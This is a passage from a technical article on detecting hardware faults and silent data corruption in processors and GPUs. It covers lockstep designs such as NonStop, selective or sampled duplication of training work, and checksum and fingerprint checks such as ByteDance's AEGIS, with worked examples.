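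Webb doesn't say why IBM made this change. The processor shared arithmetic circuits with POWER6, a chip for IBM's other servers, and IBM (2007) describes POWER6's error handling as a joint project of the two design teams. Designing the checkers once for both chips may have made them worthwhile again, and a second copy of everything would have been harder to fit on a chip with four cores.

### NonStop and the end of the shared clock

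Tandem Computers, which later became part of HP, shipped its first NonStop machine in 1976 (Bartlett and Spainhower, *Commercial fault tolerance*, 2004). The machine was designed for online transaction processing, such as recording a bank withdrawal while the customer waits (Bartlett, *A NonStop Kernel*). Important programs ran as two copies on separate processors. One copy did the work and sent updates to the other, which took over if the first copy's processor stopped. This arrangement fails if a faulty processor keeps running and sends out wrong data, so every processor had to check itself for faults.

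*NonStop Advanced Architecture*, by Bernick, Bruckert and colleagues, describes how error checking changed in NonStop computers. The earliest machines had custom processors with error-detecting codes. For about sixteen years before 2005, each NonStop processor consisted of two standard microprocessors on the same clock, and a circuit compared their outputs after each operation. The goal was less than one undetected corruption per billion hours per processor, about one five-hundredth of the rate that ByteDance later measured on its GPUs.

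By 2005, newer microprocessors no longer behaved identically enough for lockstep comparison. When two signals arrive at almost the same moment, a circuit called an arbiter sets their order. Either order gives a correct result, but two healthy chips may order the signals differently, and the comparator then reports a fault. Chips had also begun to vary their clock speed to save power. Smaller transistors had more upsets, and a chip that paused to repair one fell behind its partner. With several cores on a chip, one failure could also disable several processors at once.

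An HP design due to ship in mid-2005 runs the same program on two or three nearly standard servers, each with its own clock. The servers may run at different speeds, find different data in their caches and repair small errors on their own. A voting circuit compares only their output to the network, which also carries all traffic to disks and other devices. The circuit releases nothing until a majority agrees, so unlike the comparator in a brake controller, it stops wrong values before they leave the computer.

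The servers still have to compute identical results, and most of the design work went into ensuring this. A program can't read incoming data until all the servers have received it. The servers read the time from a shared clock, because their own clocks would differ slightly. Interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its work to handle something else, must take effect at the same point in the program on every server. Each server proposes a numbered point slightly ahead, and all of them use the highest number. If one proposes point 503 and another 505, both handle the interrupt at 505.

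With three servers, the one that disagrees with the other two is identified as faulty, and the program continues on those two. After a random upset, the faulty server can copy its memory from a healthy one and rejoin in under ten minutes. With two servers, a mismatch usually halts that processor, and others in the machine take over its work within a few seconds. Bernick and colleagues consider this takeover time quite satisfactory for transactions but too long for the most demanding real-time control.

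HP also offered a way to break some ties between two servers. If one has recently restarted after an error, or has needed unusually many memory corrections, the voter can use the other's output. This assumes that faults tend to recur in the same hardware. ByteDance saw such repeated faults, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable, but its engineers found that memory corrections did not help identify faulty arithmetic.

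Bernick and colleagues expected the new machines to run 5% to 10% slower than a conventional processor, and the extra servers added to the cost. In return, HP could use cheaper standard hardware and faster clocks.

### What lockstep presumes

Lockstep's first requirement is identical execution. Even HP's looser version needed every server to produce the same output, bit for bit. Healthy GPUs do this only if engineers have made the job bitwise deterministic.

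Lockstep is also designed for systems that must react quickly. A brake controller must respond within milliseconds, which justifies checking every cycle. A training job can return to an earlier checkpoint even if an alarm comes an hour late. If that checkpoint is uncorrupted, the delay wastes some computing time but doesn't injure anyone.

The number of chips matters because each alarm stops work. A single controller could tolerate one false alarm in ten years of continuous running. At the same rate, ten thousand lockstep pairs would raise a false alarm about every nine hours, and if they were all running one training job, each alarm would interrupt the whole job.

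Finally, lockstep requires at least twice the hardware being checked. This was practical on the G5 because most of its transistors were in memory arrays, which IBM protected by other means. The owner of a GPU cluster can't add a second set of execution units to finished chips and would have to pair whole GPUs, including their memory.

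## Deciding how much accelerator work to run twice

An operator can check results with less overhead than full lockstep by giving up some of what lockstep provides, such as immediate comparison, separate hardware or the checking of every result.

| Method | Extra cost | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of circuits inside the chip | More silicon, which only the chip's maker can add | Design errors |
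| Repeat everything later on the same chip | Up to twice the computing time, less if the chip has idle time | Defects that give the same wrong answer again |
| Repeat everything on another chip | Twice the chips | Design errors |
| Repeat a random sample on another chip | In proportion to the sample | Design errors and most one-off upsets |

### What duplication costs on a GPU

Running everything twice doubles the time only if the hardware was fully busy to begin with. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) gives a simple test for spare capacity. Arithmetic limits the speed of an operation if

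operations performed / bytes moved > peak operations per second / peak bytes per second

Otherwise memory limits the speed, and the GPU can repeat the arithmetic in units that would have stood idle.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in a 16-bit format takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> operations and moves at least 6*n*<sup>2</sup> bytes, so the ratio of operations to bytes is *n*/3. For *n* = 4,096, it is about 1,365 operations per byte. If a GPU can perform 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, repeating this multiplication would take extra time. By contrast, when a language model writes one word at a time for a single user, it uses each two-byte parameter for one multiplication and one addition. This is one operation per byte, so nearly all the arithmetic units are idle.

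Training consists largely of big multiplications, but its GPUs also spend time waiting for one another. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that calculation took up only 31.5% of each training step for the model Mistral-Large and 20.8% for Llama-4-Scout, and that communication took up most of the rest. Doubling the calculation should therefore make a Mistral-Large step 31.5% longer, which lowers throughput by 24% rather than by half. The measured loss was close to 24%.

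SpareTrain reduces the loss further. Many training jobs already recompute some results to save memory, and SpareTrain uses this recomputation as the second run. It postpones much of the other repetition until the GPU is waiting for data. The table shows the average loss of throughput, with ranges where it varied with the memory available:

| Model | Plain duplication | SpareTrain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27–35% | 3–14% |
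| Mistral-Large | 25–27% | 6–11% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 19% | 8–10% |

Park and colleagues used at most 32 GPUs, and a job that spends less time waiting would lose more throughput. If calculation took up 70% of each step, plain duplication would lower throughput by 41%, and the idle time would probably be too short to fit all the repeated calculations.

*TrainSDC* runs only one part of the model twice, the calculation of queries and keys, which are used in attention to calculate how much words matter to one another. In its experiments, faults there changed the loss only modestly at first but did the most lasting damage of any in the forward pass. Repeating this calculation and protecting the others with two methods that take less computation added 1.65% to the running time for one small model and 6.76% for another.

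But duplication alone did little. In the milder of two tests on a Llama model, faults raised the final loss by 0.0172 without protection and by 0.0169 when only the query and key calculation was duplicated. Nearly all the improvement came from the other protections. *TrainSDC* also assumes that faults are transient, so repeating a calculation on the same GPU will not produce the same error.

### Running a program twice on a car's GPU

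In a conventional car, a lockstep microcontroller can supervise a less reliable chip and switch off the function or alert the driver when the chip fails. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues point out in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* that a self-driving car may have no safe state to fall back on, because it must keep steering and braking. The GPU that recognises obstacles must then meet the strictest safety requirements itself.

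ISO 26262 lets designers build a class D function from two class B components if no single fault can make both fail in the same way. In 2019, driving computers such as Nvidia's Xavier counted as class B. Alcaide and colleagues concluded that year, from the details available, that such a computer could reach the higher classes by performing a function twice, for example on its GPU and on a separate deep-learning accelerator.

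Two different processors are unlikely to share a defect, but using them means engineers have to design and test two versions of the software. The versions may also give slightly different numbers on healthy hardware, in which case the computer can't compare the outputs bit by bit and has to check whether they agree about the obstacles.

Alcaide and colleagues propose running the same program twice on one ordinary GPU. A lockstep microcontroller gives each copy its own input data, starts both, collects the results and compares them. The two copies must use different cores, so that one defective core can't corrupt both. They should also run slightly out of step, as lockstep cores do.

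Nvidia does not publish how its GPUs assign work to cores, so the researchers sorted programs by how the two copies overlap:

- **Short programs** finish before the second copy starts, so both copies may use the same core. The microcontroller can run these itself. A program that takes a few microseconds on the GPU would typically take less than a millisecond there, even at a hundredth of the speed.
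- **Heavy programs** need more than half of the GPU, so the second copy waits and may then use the same cores. Engineers can split such a program into smaller parts that fit side by side.
- **Other programs** run at the same time, and in the researchers' tests their copies used different cores without any intervention.

*High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, by the same team, proposes two scheduling rules that chip makers could build into a GPU. The first gives each copy of a program half of the cores. The second runs the copies one after the other and starts the second copy on a different core, so that every block of work runs on a new core. A program that can fill the whole GPU would take about twice as long under either rule, but one that needs less than half of it would slow down only a little under the first.

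*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) also proposes limiting lockstep, because software can't use the second core of a lockstep pair for anything else. It confines lockstep to a small group of supervising cores, the "safety island". The supervising cores can make two ordinary cores run the same critical task, one slightly behind the other, and those two cores can do separate work at other times.

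### When a chip repeats its own mistake

SpareTrain repeats each operation on the same GPU, so it can miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time. For instance, the faulty Facebook core that computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 would have done so both times, and the two results would have matched.

In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) call an error consistent if the same instruction, given the same inputs on the same hardware, always produces the same wrong result, and inconsistent if the result can vary. They argue that defects with inconsistent errors are more likely to escape factory tests, because the right inputs are enough to expose a consistent error, but an inconsistent one appears only when the processor is also in the right internal state.

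Even a permanent fault can cause inconsistent errors. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a processor in which one signal always indicated that an input was ready, then had it perform the same multiplication twice in a row. The first multiplication started before its input had arrived and used zero instead. The input had arrived by the second multiplication, which gave the right answer.

They also tested the idea on more than 3,000 Google servers that engineers suspected or knew to be defective. Repeating individual instructions and comparing the results exposed 39% more defective servers than the same programs' built-in final checks. The servers used ordinary processors rather than accelerators, but the result shows that repeating work on the same chip can find many real defects.

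Its success depends on how often a second run reproduces the error. Suppose the first run was wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the second run is wrong too, and *s* the probability that two wrong answers match. The comparison then detects the error with probability

1 − *ps*

If a chip goes wrong once in a million runs and the runs are independent, *p* is one in a million and a repeat catches almost every error. If the chip always gives the same wrong answer, *p* and *s* are both 1 and a repeat catches nothing. Errors that come in bursts fall between these cases. *p* is higher immediately after such an error, so waiting before the second run helps.

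ByteDance's experience also favours repeating work on the same chip. Lei and colleagues found 12 of their 18 incidents by having a GPU repeat a computation later and comparing the results. All 18 incidents were irregular. One GPU, for example, gave three kinds of wrong answer to the same multiplication: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

But these checks were more likely to catch irregular defects than consistent ones. Even when a checksum flagged an error, the system normally confirmed an incident only if a replay gave a different result, and it appears to have run the replay on the same GPU. A GPU that repeated its mistake exactly would have passed. The ByteDance data therefore can't show that consistent defects are rare.

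Bitwise determinism makes repeated results comparable, but it can also make this blind spot worse. For some operations, Zheng and colleagues fix which GPU core handles which row of data, so a repeat sends each row back to the same core. The car researchers try to prevent this. Running the repeat on another core would expose a defect confined to the first core, and running it on another GPU would also expose defects in memory or in circuits that the cores share.

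### Why data-parallel groups don't check one another

A large training job already runs many copies of the same model on different GPUs, but comparing them doesn't expose faults as it does in a flight computer, where the copies receive the same inputs. Each data-parallel group processes different text, so the gradients should differ between groups, and a difference is not evidence of a fault. Comparing the copies after the training step doesn't help either, because they all apply the same update.

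The groups can be compared only if they process the same text. When Zheng and colleagues suspect a defective GPU, they split the cluster in half and feed both halves the same batch. Doing this at every step would amount to full duplication, because the job would learn from only half as much text.

An operator could instead run work twice only occasionally. In one step out of a hundred, chosen at random, the groups would pair up, and both groups in each pair would process the same text. Every group already holds the same parameters, so only the text would have to be shared. The two groups would compare their gradients before adding them to the total. The job would lose half of the useful work in 1% of its steps, or 0.5% overall. If two groups disagreed, a third could repeat the work to show which was wrong.

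This requires bitwise determinism, and it identifies a group of chips rather than the defective chip. It also relies on finding a persistent defect from a small share of its errors.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose an operator repeats a random fraction *f* of all pieces of work on a healthy chip. Each corrupted piece then has a probability *f* of being in the sample, however often the defective chip goes wrong. The chance that the first *k* corrupted pieces all escape is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the average number of corrupted pieces up to and including the first one caught is

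1/*f*

With *f* = 1%, that is 100 corrupted pieces, 99 of which escape:

| How often the chip is wrong | Average pieces processed before the catch | Corrupted pieces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 billion | 100 |

A defective chip that is rarely wrong stays in service much longer, but on average it corrupts no more pieces in total. This is useful because error rates differ widely between defective chips, and an operator seldom knows a chip's rate in advance. The figure of 100 is only an average. Half of defective chips would be caught by their 69th corrupted piece, but about one in twenty would corrupt 300 or more.

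The operator has only one chance to detect a one-off upset. If 1% of the work is run twice (*f* = 1%), 99 out of 100 upsets go undetected, and catching the other one does not help prevent the next. Sampling therefore suits clusters on the ground, where defects are much more common than radiation upsets.

If the sample is rerun on the same chip, the chip corrupts an average of 1/(*f*(1 − *ps*)) pieces of work before a check catches it, where *f* is the fraction of work sampled and *ps* is the chance that the second run reproduces the same wrong answer. When *f* is 1%, the average is 200 pieces if *ps* is 50% and 10,000 if *ps* is 99%. If *ps* is 100%, the checks never catch the chip, however large the sample.

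The operator must also choose pieces individually and at random. If the checks instead cover everything in one hour out of a hundred, and a chip's errors come in short bursts of 1,000, each burst has only about a 1% chance of falling in a checked hour. The chip then corrupts around 100,000 pieces on average before the operator catches it.

The harm depends on the size of a piece. If a piece is one chip's work for a whole training step, 99 bad steps reach the model. That may be tolerable in a run of many thousands of steps, because in the LLM-PRISM simulations the finished model's perplexity stayed normal when defects struck in 1% of steps or fewer. If a piece is a single matrix multiplication, a chip that gets every one wrong will probably be caught within its first few hundred multiplications. However, checking single multiplications on another chip requires sending that chip the inputs,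 which are much larger than the text for a training step.

### How large the sample should be

A larger sample costs more computing time but lets fewer errors through. Let *λ* be the number of chips that become defective per chip-hour of work, and *d* the average damage from one corrupted piece, measured in chip-hours. If repeating a piece costs as much as computing it the first time, the total cost per chip-hour is

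*f* + *λd*(1/*f* − 1)

As long as *λd* is below 1, this is lowest when *f* = √(*λd*).

ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours suggest a *λ* of about 3.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A 1% sample is then the best choice if *d*, the average loss from a corrupted piece, is about 270 GPU-hours, or a minute and a half of a 10,000-GPU job. Nobody can estimate *d* well, since most corrupted steps do little harm and a few ruin a run. Because the best sample size depends on the square root of *d*, an estimate of *d* that is wrong by a factor of 100 makes the sample size wrong by only a factor of 10.

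By the same formula, duplicating everything on other chips would make sense only if each corrupted piece wasted about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or eleven days of the whole job. A loss that large is hard to imagine in training, where engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### When to duplicate everything

For one-off upsets the calculation comes out differently. If they occur *μ* times per chip-hour, the total cost is

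*f* + *μd*(1 − *f*)

This is a straight line in *f*, so it is lowest when we check either everything or nothing. Checking everything is better when *μd* is above 1. Google's beam tests suggest about nine silent corruptions per chip per year in orbit, so full duplication there would be worthwhile if each one did damage equivalent to more than about 1,000 chip-hours. A wrong answer to a single query does far less damage, but an error that spoiled a large training run could easily do more.

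A self-driving car needs full duplication for another reason. A wrong steering decision can kill someone before a second sampled error reveals the defect, and no checkpoint can undo it. The same is true of any accelerator whose output triggers an irreversible action.

Full duplication on the same chip can also be worthwhile when it slows the work only slightly. An operator whose GPUs spend most of their time waiting might accept a 3% loss of throughput to catch nearly every irregular error. The operator would still need occasional checks on another chip, or tests with known answers, to find consistent errors.

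Finally, some calculations are small enough to run twice everywhere. In one ByteDance job, a GPU got a remainder wrong while computing token IDs, and the whole job stopped when the program crashed trying to use those IDs to look up data outside the table. Repeating the remainder calculation on another processor would have taken a negligible share of the step's time.

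## Checking the arithmetic inside a training step

Repeating one remainder calculation takes almost no time, but most of a training step consists of large matrix multiplications, which take far longer to repeat. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) describes a check that needs much less computation than a second multiplication. It compares sums of rows and columns, called checksums, that must agree if the multiplication is correct. People who multiplied matrices by hand already used such sums to catch their mistakes, and Huang and Abraham developed them into a systematic method for computers with many processors.

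### Checking a product by its sums

Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose entries add up to 41 and 93 respectively.

A shorter calculation gives the same sums without using *C*. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by this column gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If **1** stands for a column of ones, the rule is

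(*AB*) · **1** = *A* · (*B* · **1**)

A similar rule holds for the columns of *C*, which should add up to 62 and 72. Now suppose a fault changes the 50 to 58:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | **101** | **93** |
| Actual sum | 62 | **80** | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | **72** | | |

Only row 2 and column 2 have the wrong sum, so the error is where they cross. Both sums are too high by 8, and subtracting 8 from 58 restores the right answer.

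Newer versions often locate the error with a second, weighted sum for each row, which multiplies the first number by 1, the second by 2 and so on (Gao, Hua and Chen, *V-ABFT*, 2026). In row 2, the plain sum is too high by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in column 2.

Errors can cancel. If one number in a row is 8 too high and another is 8 too low, the row sum doesn't change, although two column sums do. Errors can pass every row and column check only if at least four numbers are wrong, such as four at the corners of a rectangle. The checks also can't detect a wrong input, because both calculations would use it.

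Triple modular redundancy can protect any circuit, but it needs three times the hardware. Checksums add much less overhead but work only for operations that preserve the sums, such as matrix addition and multiplication. Neural networks also contain many operations that do not preserve them.

### The cost of a check

For *n* × *n* matrices, adding up the rows of *B* takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> operations, multiplying *A* by the result takes 2*n*<sup>2</sup>, and adding up the rows of *C* takes another *n*<sup>2</sup>. The multiplication itself takes 2*n*<sup>3</sup>, so a row check adds

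4*n*<sup>2</sup> / 2*n*<sup>3</sup> = 2/*n*

or about 0.05% for *n* = 4,096.

The extra time can be much longer than that, because adding up a matrix involves little arithmetic for each number the chip must fetch from memory. The GPU in the earlier example performs 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so the multiplication takes as long as moving about 27*n*<sup>2</sup> bytes. Reading all three matrices again, at two bytes per number, moves 6*n*<sup>2</sup> bytes, which would add 22% to the running time.

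Engineers therefore try to compute the sums within the multiplication program, while the numbers are on the chip. Even so, the checked multiplications that Gao and colleagues built for Huawei's Ascend accelerators ran 11.98% slower on average.

### Why rounding hides faults

In the small example, the two sums agreed exactly because all the numbers were integers. When numbers are rounded, the sums usually differ a little even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a threshold. Huang and Abraham warned that rounding could cause false alarms but left the numerical analysis to others. *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, by Turmon, Granat and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied checksum tests for matrix and Fourier calculations that could detect errors caused by upsets such as particle strikes.

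The problem is worse in the low-precision formats that training uses. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even numbers, so rounding can change a result of that size by up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such results, the rounding errors partly cancel but still typically add up to about 37. A fault that changed one result by 20 would be indistinguishable from this rounding error.

The classical threshold is proportional to *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products the chip adds for each result and *u* is the relative rounding error of the number format. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) points out that the theory behind this threshold requires *Ku* to be at most 0.01. For *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, 4 in FP16 and 32 in bfloat16. The theory therefore gives no valid threshold for either 16-bit format.

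The researchers from Harvard and Amazon who trained models on 15 defective servers also tried a checksum test on those servers. The test raised false alarms on healthy servers when run in bfloat16, so they ran it in 32-bit arithmetic, where it regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15. They suggest that most errors were too small to exceed the test's threshold or happened outside matrix multiplication. Some errors may have been missed because the threshold was too high. According to Gao and colleagues, worst-case thresholds of this kind are 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as actual rounding errors.

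Khosla set a threshold by measurement instead. He multiplied random bfloat16 matrices 20,000 times on one healthy GPU, which gave about 80 million row checks. He then fitted a statistical distribution to the largest discrepancies and chose a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. To test it, he flipped bits in the finished products, 200 times for each group of bits:

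| Single bit flipped | Share caught |
|---|---|
| One of the four upper exponent bits | 83% |
| Sign | 78% |
| One of the four lower exponent bits | 69% |
| One of the four upper fraction bits | 5% |
| One of the three lower fraction bits | 0% |

Overall, the check caught 76% of exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. Some of these flips are hard to detect because turning an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number. The row sum then changes by less than the number's original size, and that change may be within the normal noise.

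The simulated GPU defects that Tung and colleagues studied would be hard for this check to detect. Replacing a number with zero, the most common error in their study, changes the row sum only half as much as flipping the number's sign, and errors in the low-order bits barely change the sum. But the defects usually corrupted many numbers at once, which should make a faulty multiplication easier to detect than Khosla's single flips.

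An early version of Khosla's check added all the row sums into one total, and it missed every sign and fraction flip in 1,800 tests. Comparing each row separately caught most of the sign flips. His program also missed some of the most extreme errors, because a flip can make the discrepancy infinite or NaN, and any comparison of NaN with a threshold is false. The program must explicitly treat infinite and NaN values as errors.

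The share of sign flips caught stayed between 73% and 81% as *K* rose from 512 to 8,192. He had expected faults to be harder to detect in longer multiplications, but as the number of products in each result increases, the results and their rounding errors grow at about the same rate.

Gao and colleagues calculate a new threshold for each multiplication from the matrices themselves. Their formula needs the variance of each row, which takes time to compute, so they use an upper limit:

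variance ≤ (max − mean) × (mean − min)

In bfloat16, the resulting thresholds are 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, and they caused no false alarms in the team's tests. They are far tighter than worst-case thresholds, but a fault must still cause an error much larger than the rounding error to trigger an alarm.

### Adding up before rounding

Computing the checksum before results are rounded to 16 bits works better than refining the threshold, because that rounding causes most of the noise. When a tensor core multiplies bfloat16 matrices, it adds up the products in a 32-bit accumulator and rounds each result only at the end, so a program can compute the checksum from the accumulators.

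Lei and colleagues use this approach in AEGIS, the system that found ByteDance's 18 incidents. To measure the benefit, they ran 500 training steps without faults and recorded the typical checksum discrepancy of each operation when summing in 32 bits. They then added errors of known size to randomly chosen numbers during training and repeated each test 100 times:

| Size of error relative to the typical 32-bit discrepancy | Caught with bfloat16 sums | Caught with 32-bit sums |
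|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Sums of the rounded results reached similar detection rates only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. AEGIS can probably catch errors smaller than the usual discrepancy because a suspicious checksum only makes the GPU repeat the calculation, and the two results must match in every bit.

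Gao and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1,000 times over checking FP16 results. They also found that in 16-bit and 8-bit training, the rounding noise depends on the format of the result, not that of the inputs. A check on a multiplication of 8-bit numbers with an FP16 result can therefore use the FP16 threshold.

In production, every error that Lei and colleagues located by checksum came from 32-bit sums, not bfloat16 sums. But the method requires engineers to modify the multiplication program, because other software can read only the rounded results. It also leaves a small gap, since it misses faults in the final rounding or in writing the result to memory, which happen after the program has read the accumulator.

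### A check for attention

Attention is harder to protect than a single multiplication because it involves several steps. The model calculates a query, a key and a value for each word. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, and an operation called softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for each word is the weighted average of all the values.

Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be the weight that word *i* gives to word *j*. In the backward pass, training starts from the gradient of each output, *dO<sub>i</sub>*, and computes the gradient of each value:

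*dV<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P<sub>ij</sub>* *dO<sub>i</sub>*

Adding this up over all words *j* gives

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *dV<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P<sub>ij</sub>*) *dO<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *dO<sub>i</sub>*

because the weights in the bracket sum to one. Each column of *dV* must therefore have the same sum as the matching column of *dO*.

Suppose one word has weights 0.25 and 0.75, another has weights 0.5 and 0.5, and their output gradients are 4 and 2. The value gradients are 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and 0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The output gradients and the value gradients both add up to 6. If a fault changes the 0.75 to 0.5, the value gradients become 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and no longer match the output gradients' sum.

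This check, which Lei and colleagues devised for AEGIS, covers more than the last multiplication. FlashAttention, the program that most large models use for attention, doesn't store the weights. It recomputes them in the backward pass from new scores and a number it saved for each word in the forward pass. If either the new scores or the saved number is wrong, the weights usually don't sum to one, and the check detects the error.

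The check misses a wrong query or key if the same wrong value goes into both passes, because the weights still sum to one. Such errors did lasting damage in the *TrainSDC* experiments. AEGIS can catch some of them earlier, through the checksums on the multiplications that produce queries and keys.

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes a check for the forward pass. The check adds up the numbers in each word's value vector and appends the total as an extra number. After attention, the extra number should equal the sum of the others. In a simulated accelerator, the check detected 97% to 99% of single bit flips and added about 5% to the chip area.

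It has the opposite weakness to the AEGIS check. A wrong score changes the output and the extra number in the same proportion, so the two still agree and the forward check misses the error. The forward check is best at finding errors in the averaging of values, and the backward check is best at finding errors in the weights, so a training system could use both.

### Repairing attention during training

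*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses checksums to repair errors as well as detect them. It focuses on infinity, NaN and extremely large numbers because these can ruin a training run immediately. In tests on four small language models, a single infinity or NaN inside attention made the loss NaN in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and where the error occurred.

The usual way of locating an error fails here because dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. ATTNChecker instead searches the row or column for the extreme value, then reconstructs the correct value by subtracting the other values from the checksum. It divides attention into three sections and checks each at its end. By then, an error in one query may have corrupted a whole row of scores. ATTNChecker can still repair that row, but it can't repair errors that have spread across several rows and columns.

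It detected and corrected every injected error and slowed training by 7% on average. Returning to a checkpoint after an error added up to 49 times as much time as repairing the error.

ATTNChecker is better suited to one-off errors than to defective chips. Its tests injected one error at a time, while a persistent defect can corrupt thousands of numbers in a single multiplication. It also isn't designed to repair moderate errors, which made up nearly all the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulations. Even a successful repair leaves the defective chip in service, so an operator would need to log repairs and investigate any GPU that needed several.

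### Comparing results that a GPU computes twice

Many operations have no convenient checksum, but AEGIS can still check those that the GPU already runs twice. Many jobs discard results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. Like SpareTrain, AEGIS compares the two versions, which must be identical if the job is bitwise deterministic.

AEGIS keeps only a short fingerprint of the first version, since keeping all of it for comparison would defeat the purpose of discarding it. To make the fingerprint, AEGIS combines all the numbers with XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. For example, 0101 XOR 0011 is 0110. If a single bit in the data flips, one bit of the fingerprint flips.

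However, two errors can cancel out. If the last bit flips in both numbers, they become 0100 and 0010, and the fingerprint is still 0110. This could plausibly happen because one bad circuit often affects many results in a similar way. *TrainSDC* makes such cancellations less likely by adding a second fingerprint, which mixes each number with its position before combining the results.

AEGIS takes a fingerprint only at the end of each chain of recomputed operations. An error early in the chain normally changes everything after it, so one comparison covers the whole chain, including operations such as normalisation that checksums for matrix multiplication can't cover. AEGIS doesn't need a rounding threshold, because any difference between the two runs is an error. But both runs use the same GPU, so AEGIS misses a defect that produces exactly the same error each time.

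### From a suspicious checksum to a confirmed fault

A mismatch between fingerprints is conclusive, but a large checksum discrepancy could still be rounding. AEGIS therefore confirms it in a separate stage. For an ordinary multiplication of data *A* by the model's weights *B*, it works as follows:

1. During the multiplication, the program adds up each row of the result in the 32-bit accumulators.
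2. It compares these sums with the expected ones and finds the row with the largest discrepancy.
3. If the discrepancy exceeds the current threshold, AEGIS saves that row of *A* and of the result, and adds a task to a queue.
4. When the GPU is next idle, it recomputes the saved row and compares the two versions bit by bit.
5. If they differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, so that operators can remove it and return to an earlier checkpoint.

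Saving one row is enough because the weights stay in memory anyway. With 4,096 rows, recomputing one takes 1/4,096 of the original arithmetic. Training may discard both inputs soon after computing the gradients of the weights, so AEGIS uses row and column checksums together there and saves one row, one column and the number where they cross.

GPUs have idle time because large jobs put different layers of a model on different GPUs, and each has to wait for data from its neighbours. AEGIS runs its queued tasks during these waits and reserves a short period at the end of each step for any left over.

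The threshold adapts during training. Each time a discrepancy exceeds it, AEGIS queues a replay task and temporarily raises the threshold, for example by doubling it. After a period without suspicious results, it lowers the threshold, for example by half. This works because rounding errors depend on the size of the numbers in the model, which normally changes slowly. Many errors in quick succession on one chip would raise that chip's threshold, but only after AEGIS had queued the first few for replay.

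AEGIS also warns operators about discrepancies it has not confirmed. Although data-parallel groups process different text, their rounding errors should be of similar size. At the end of each step, AEGIS finds the 90th percentile of the groups' discrepancies for each operation. It issues a warning if one group's discrepancy is far above that level, for example a million times as large.

### What AEGIS found at ByteDance

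Comparing fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and the warnings based on them found the other six.

Fingerprints covered more kinds of operations than checksums did, and ByteDance ran the checksums on only a random sample of operations to save time, so this result doesn't mean that fingerprints are twice as good at detecting faults. Jobs that recompute little would depend more heavily on checksums.

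With sampling, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. In separate tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the average slowdown was at most 1.61% with row checksums and 2.35% with row and column checksums. Over the deployment's 35 million GPU-hours, 0.86% amounts to roughly 300,000 GPU-hours, or about 17,000 per incident, which is less than two hours of a 10,000-GPU job. AEGIS would therefore save more GPU time than it uses if incidents would otherwise waste more than two hours of such a job on average.

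One incident supports the patterns that Tung and colleagues saw in their simulated GPU. A faulty GPU produced wrong numbers at regular intervals across a matrix, usually four in a row. Lei and colleagues added an instruction that recorded which part of the chip had computed each number, and found that all the errors came from one execution unit. That unit's matrix circuits gave wrong answers for inputs that its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled correctly.

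AEGIS also issued 21 warnings:

| Warnings | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 11 | Engineers reproduced faults on the GPUs concerned |
| 6 | All came from one GPU within a month, but offline tests could not reproduce a fault |
| 3 | Different GPUs, early in training, probably false alarms |
| 1 | Not explained |

At least half of the warnings were therefore correct. The GPU with six warnings probably has a defect too, because false alarms would be unlikely to keep recurring on the same device.

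Some confirmed mismatches come from software rather than faulty hardware. In one case, ByteDance's training software read invalid data and then wrote outside its allotted memory, which changed a result between the two passes. AEGIS correctly detected the change, but replacing the GPU would not have helped.

### Errors that escape the checks

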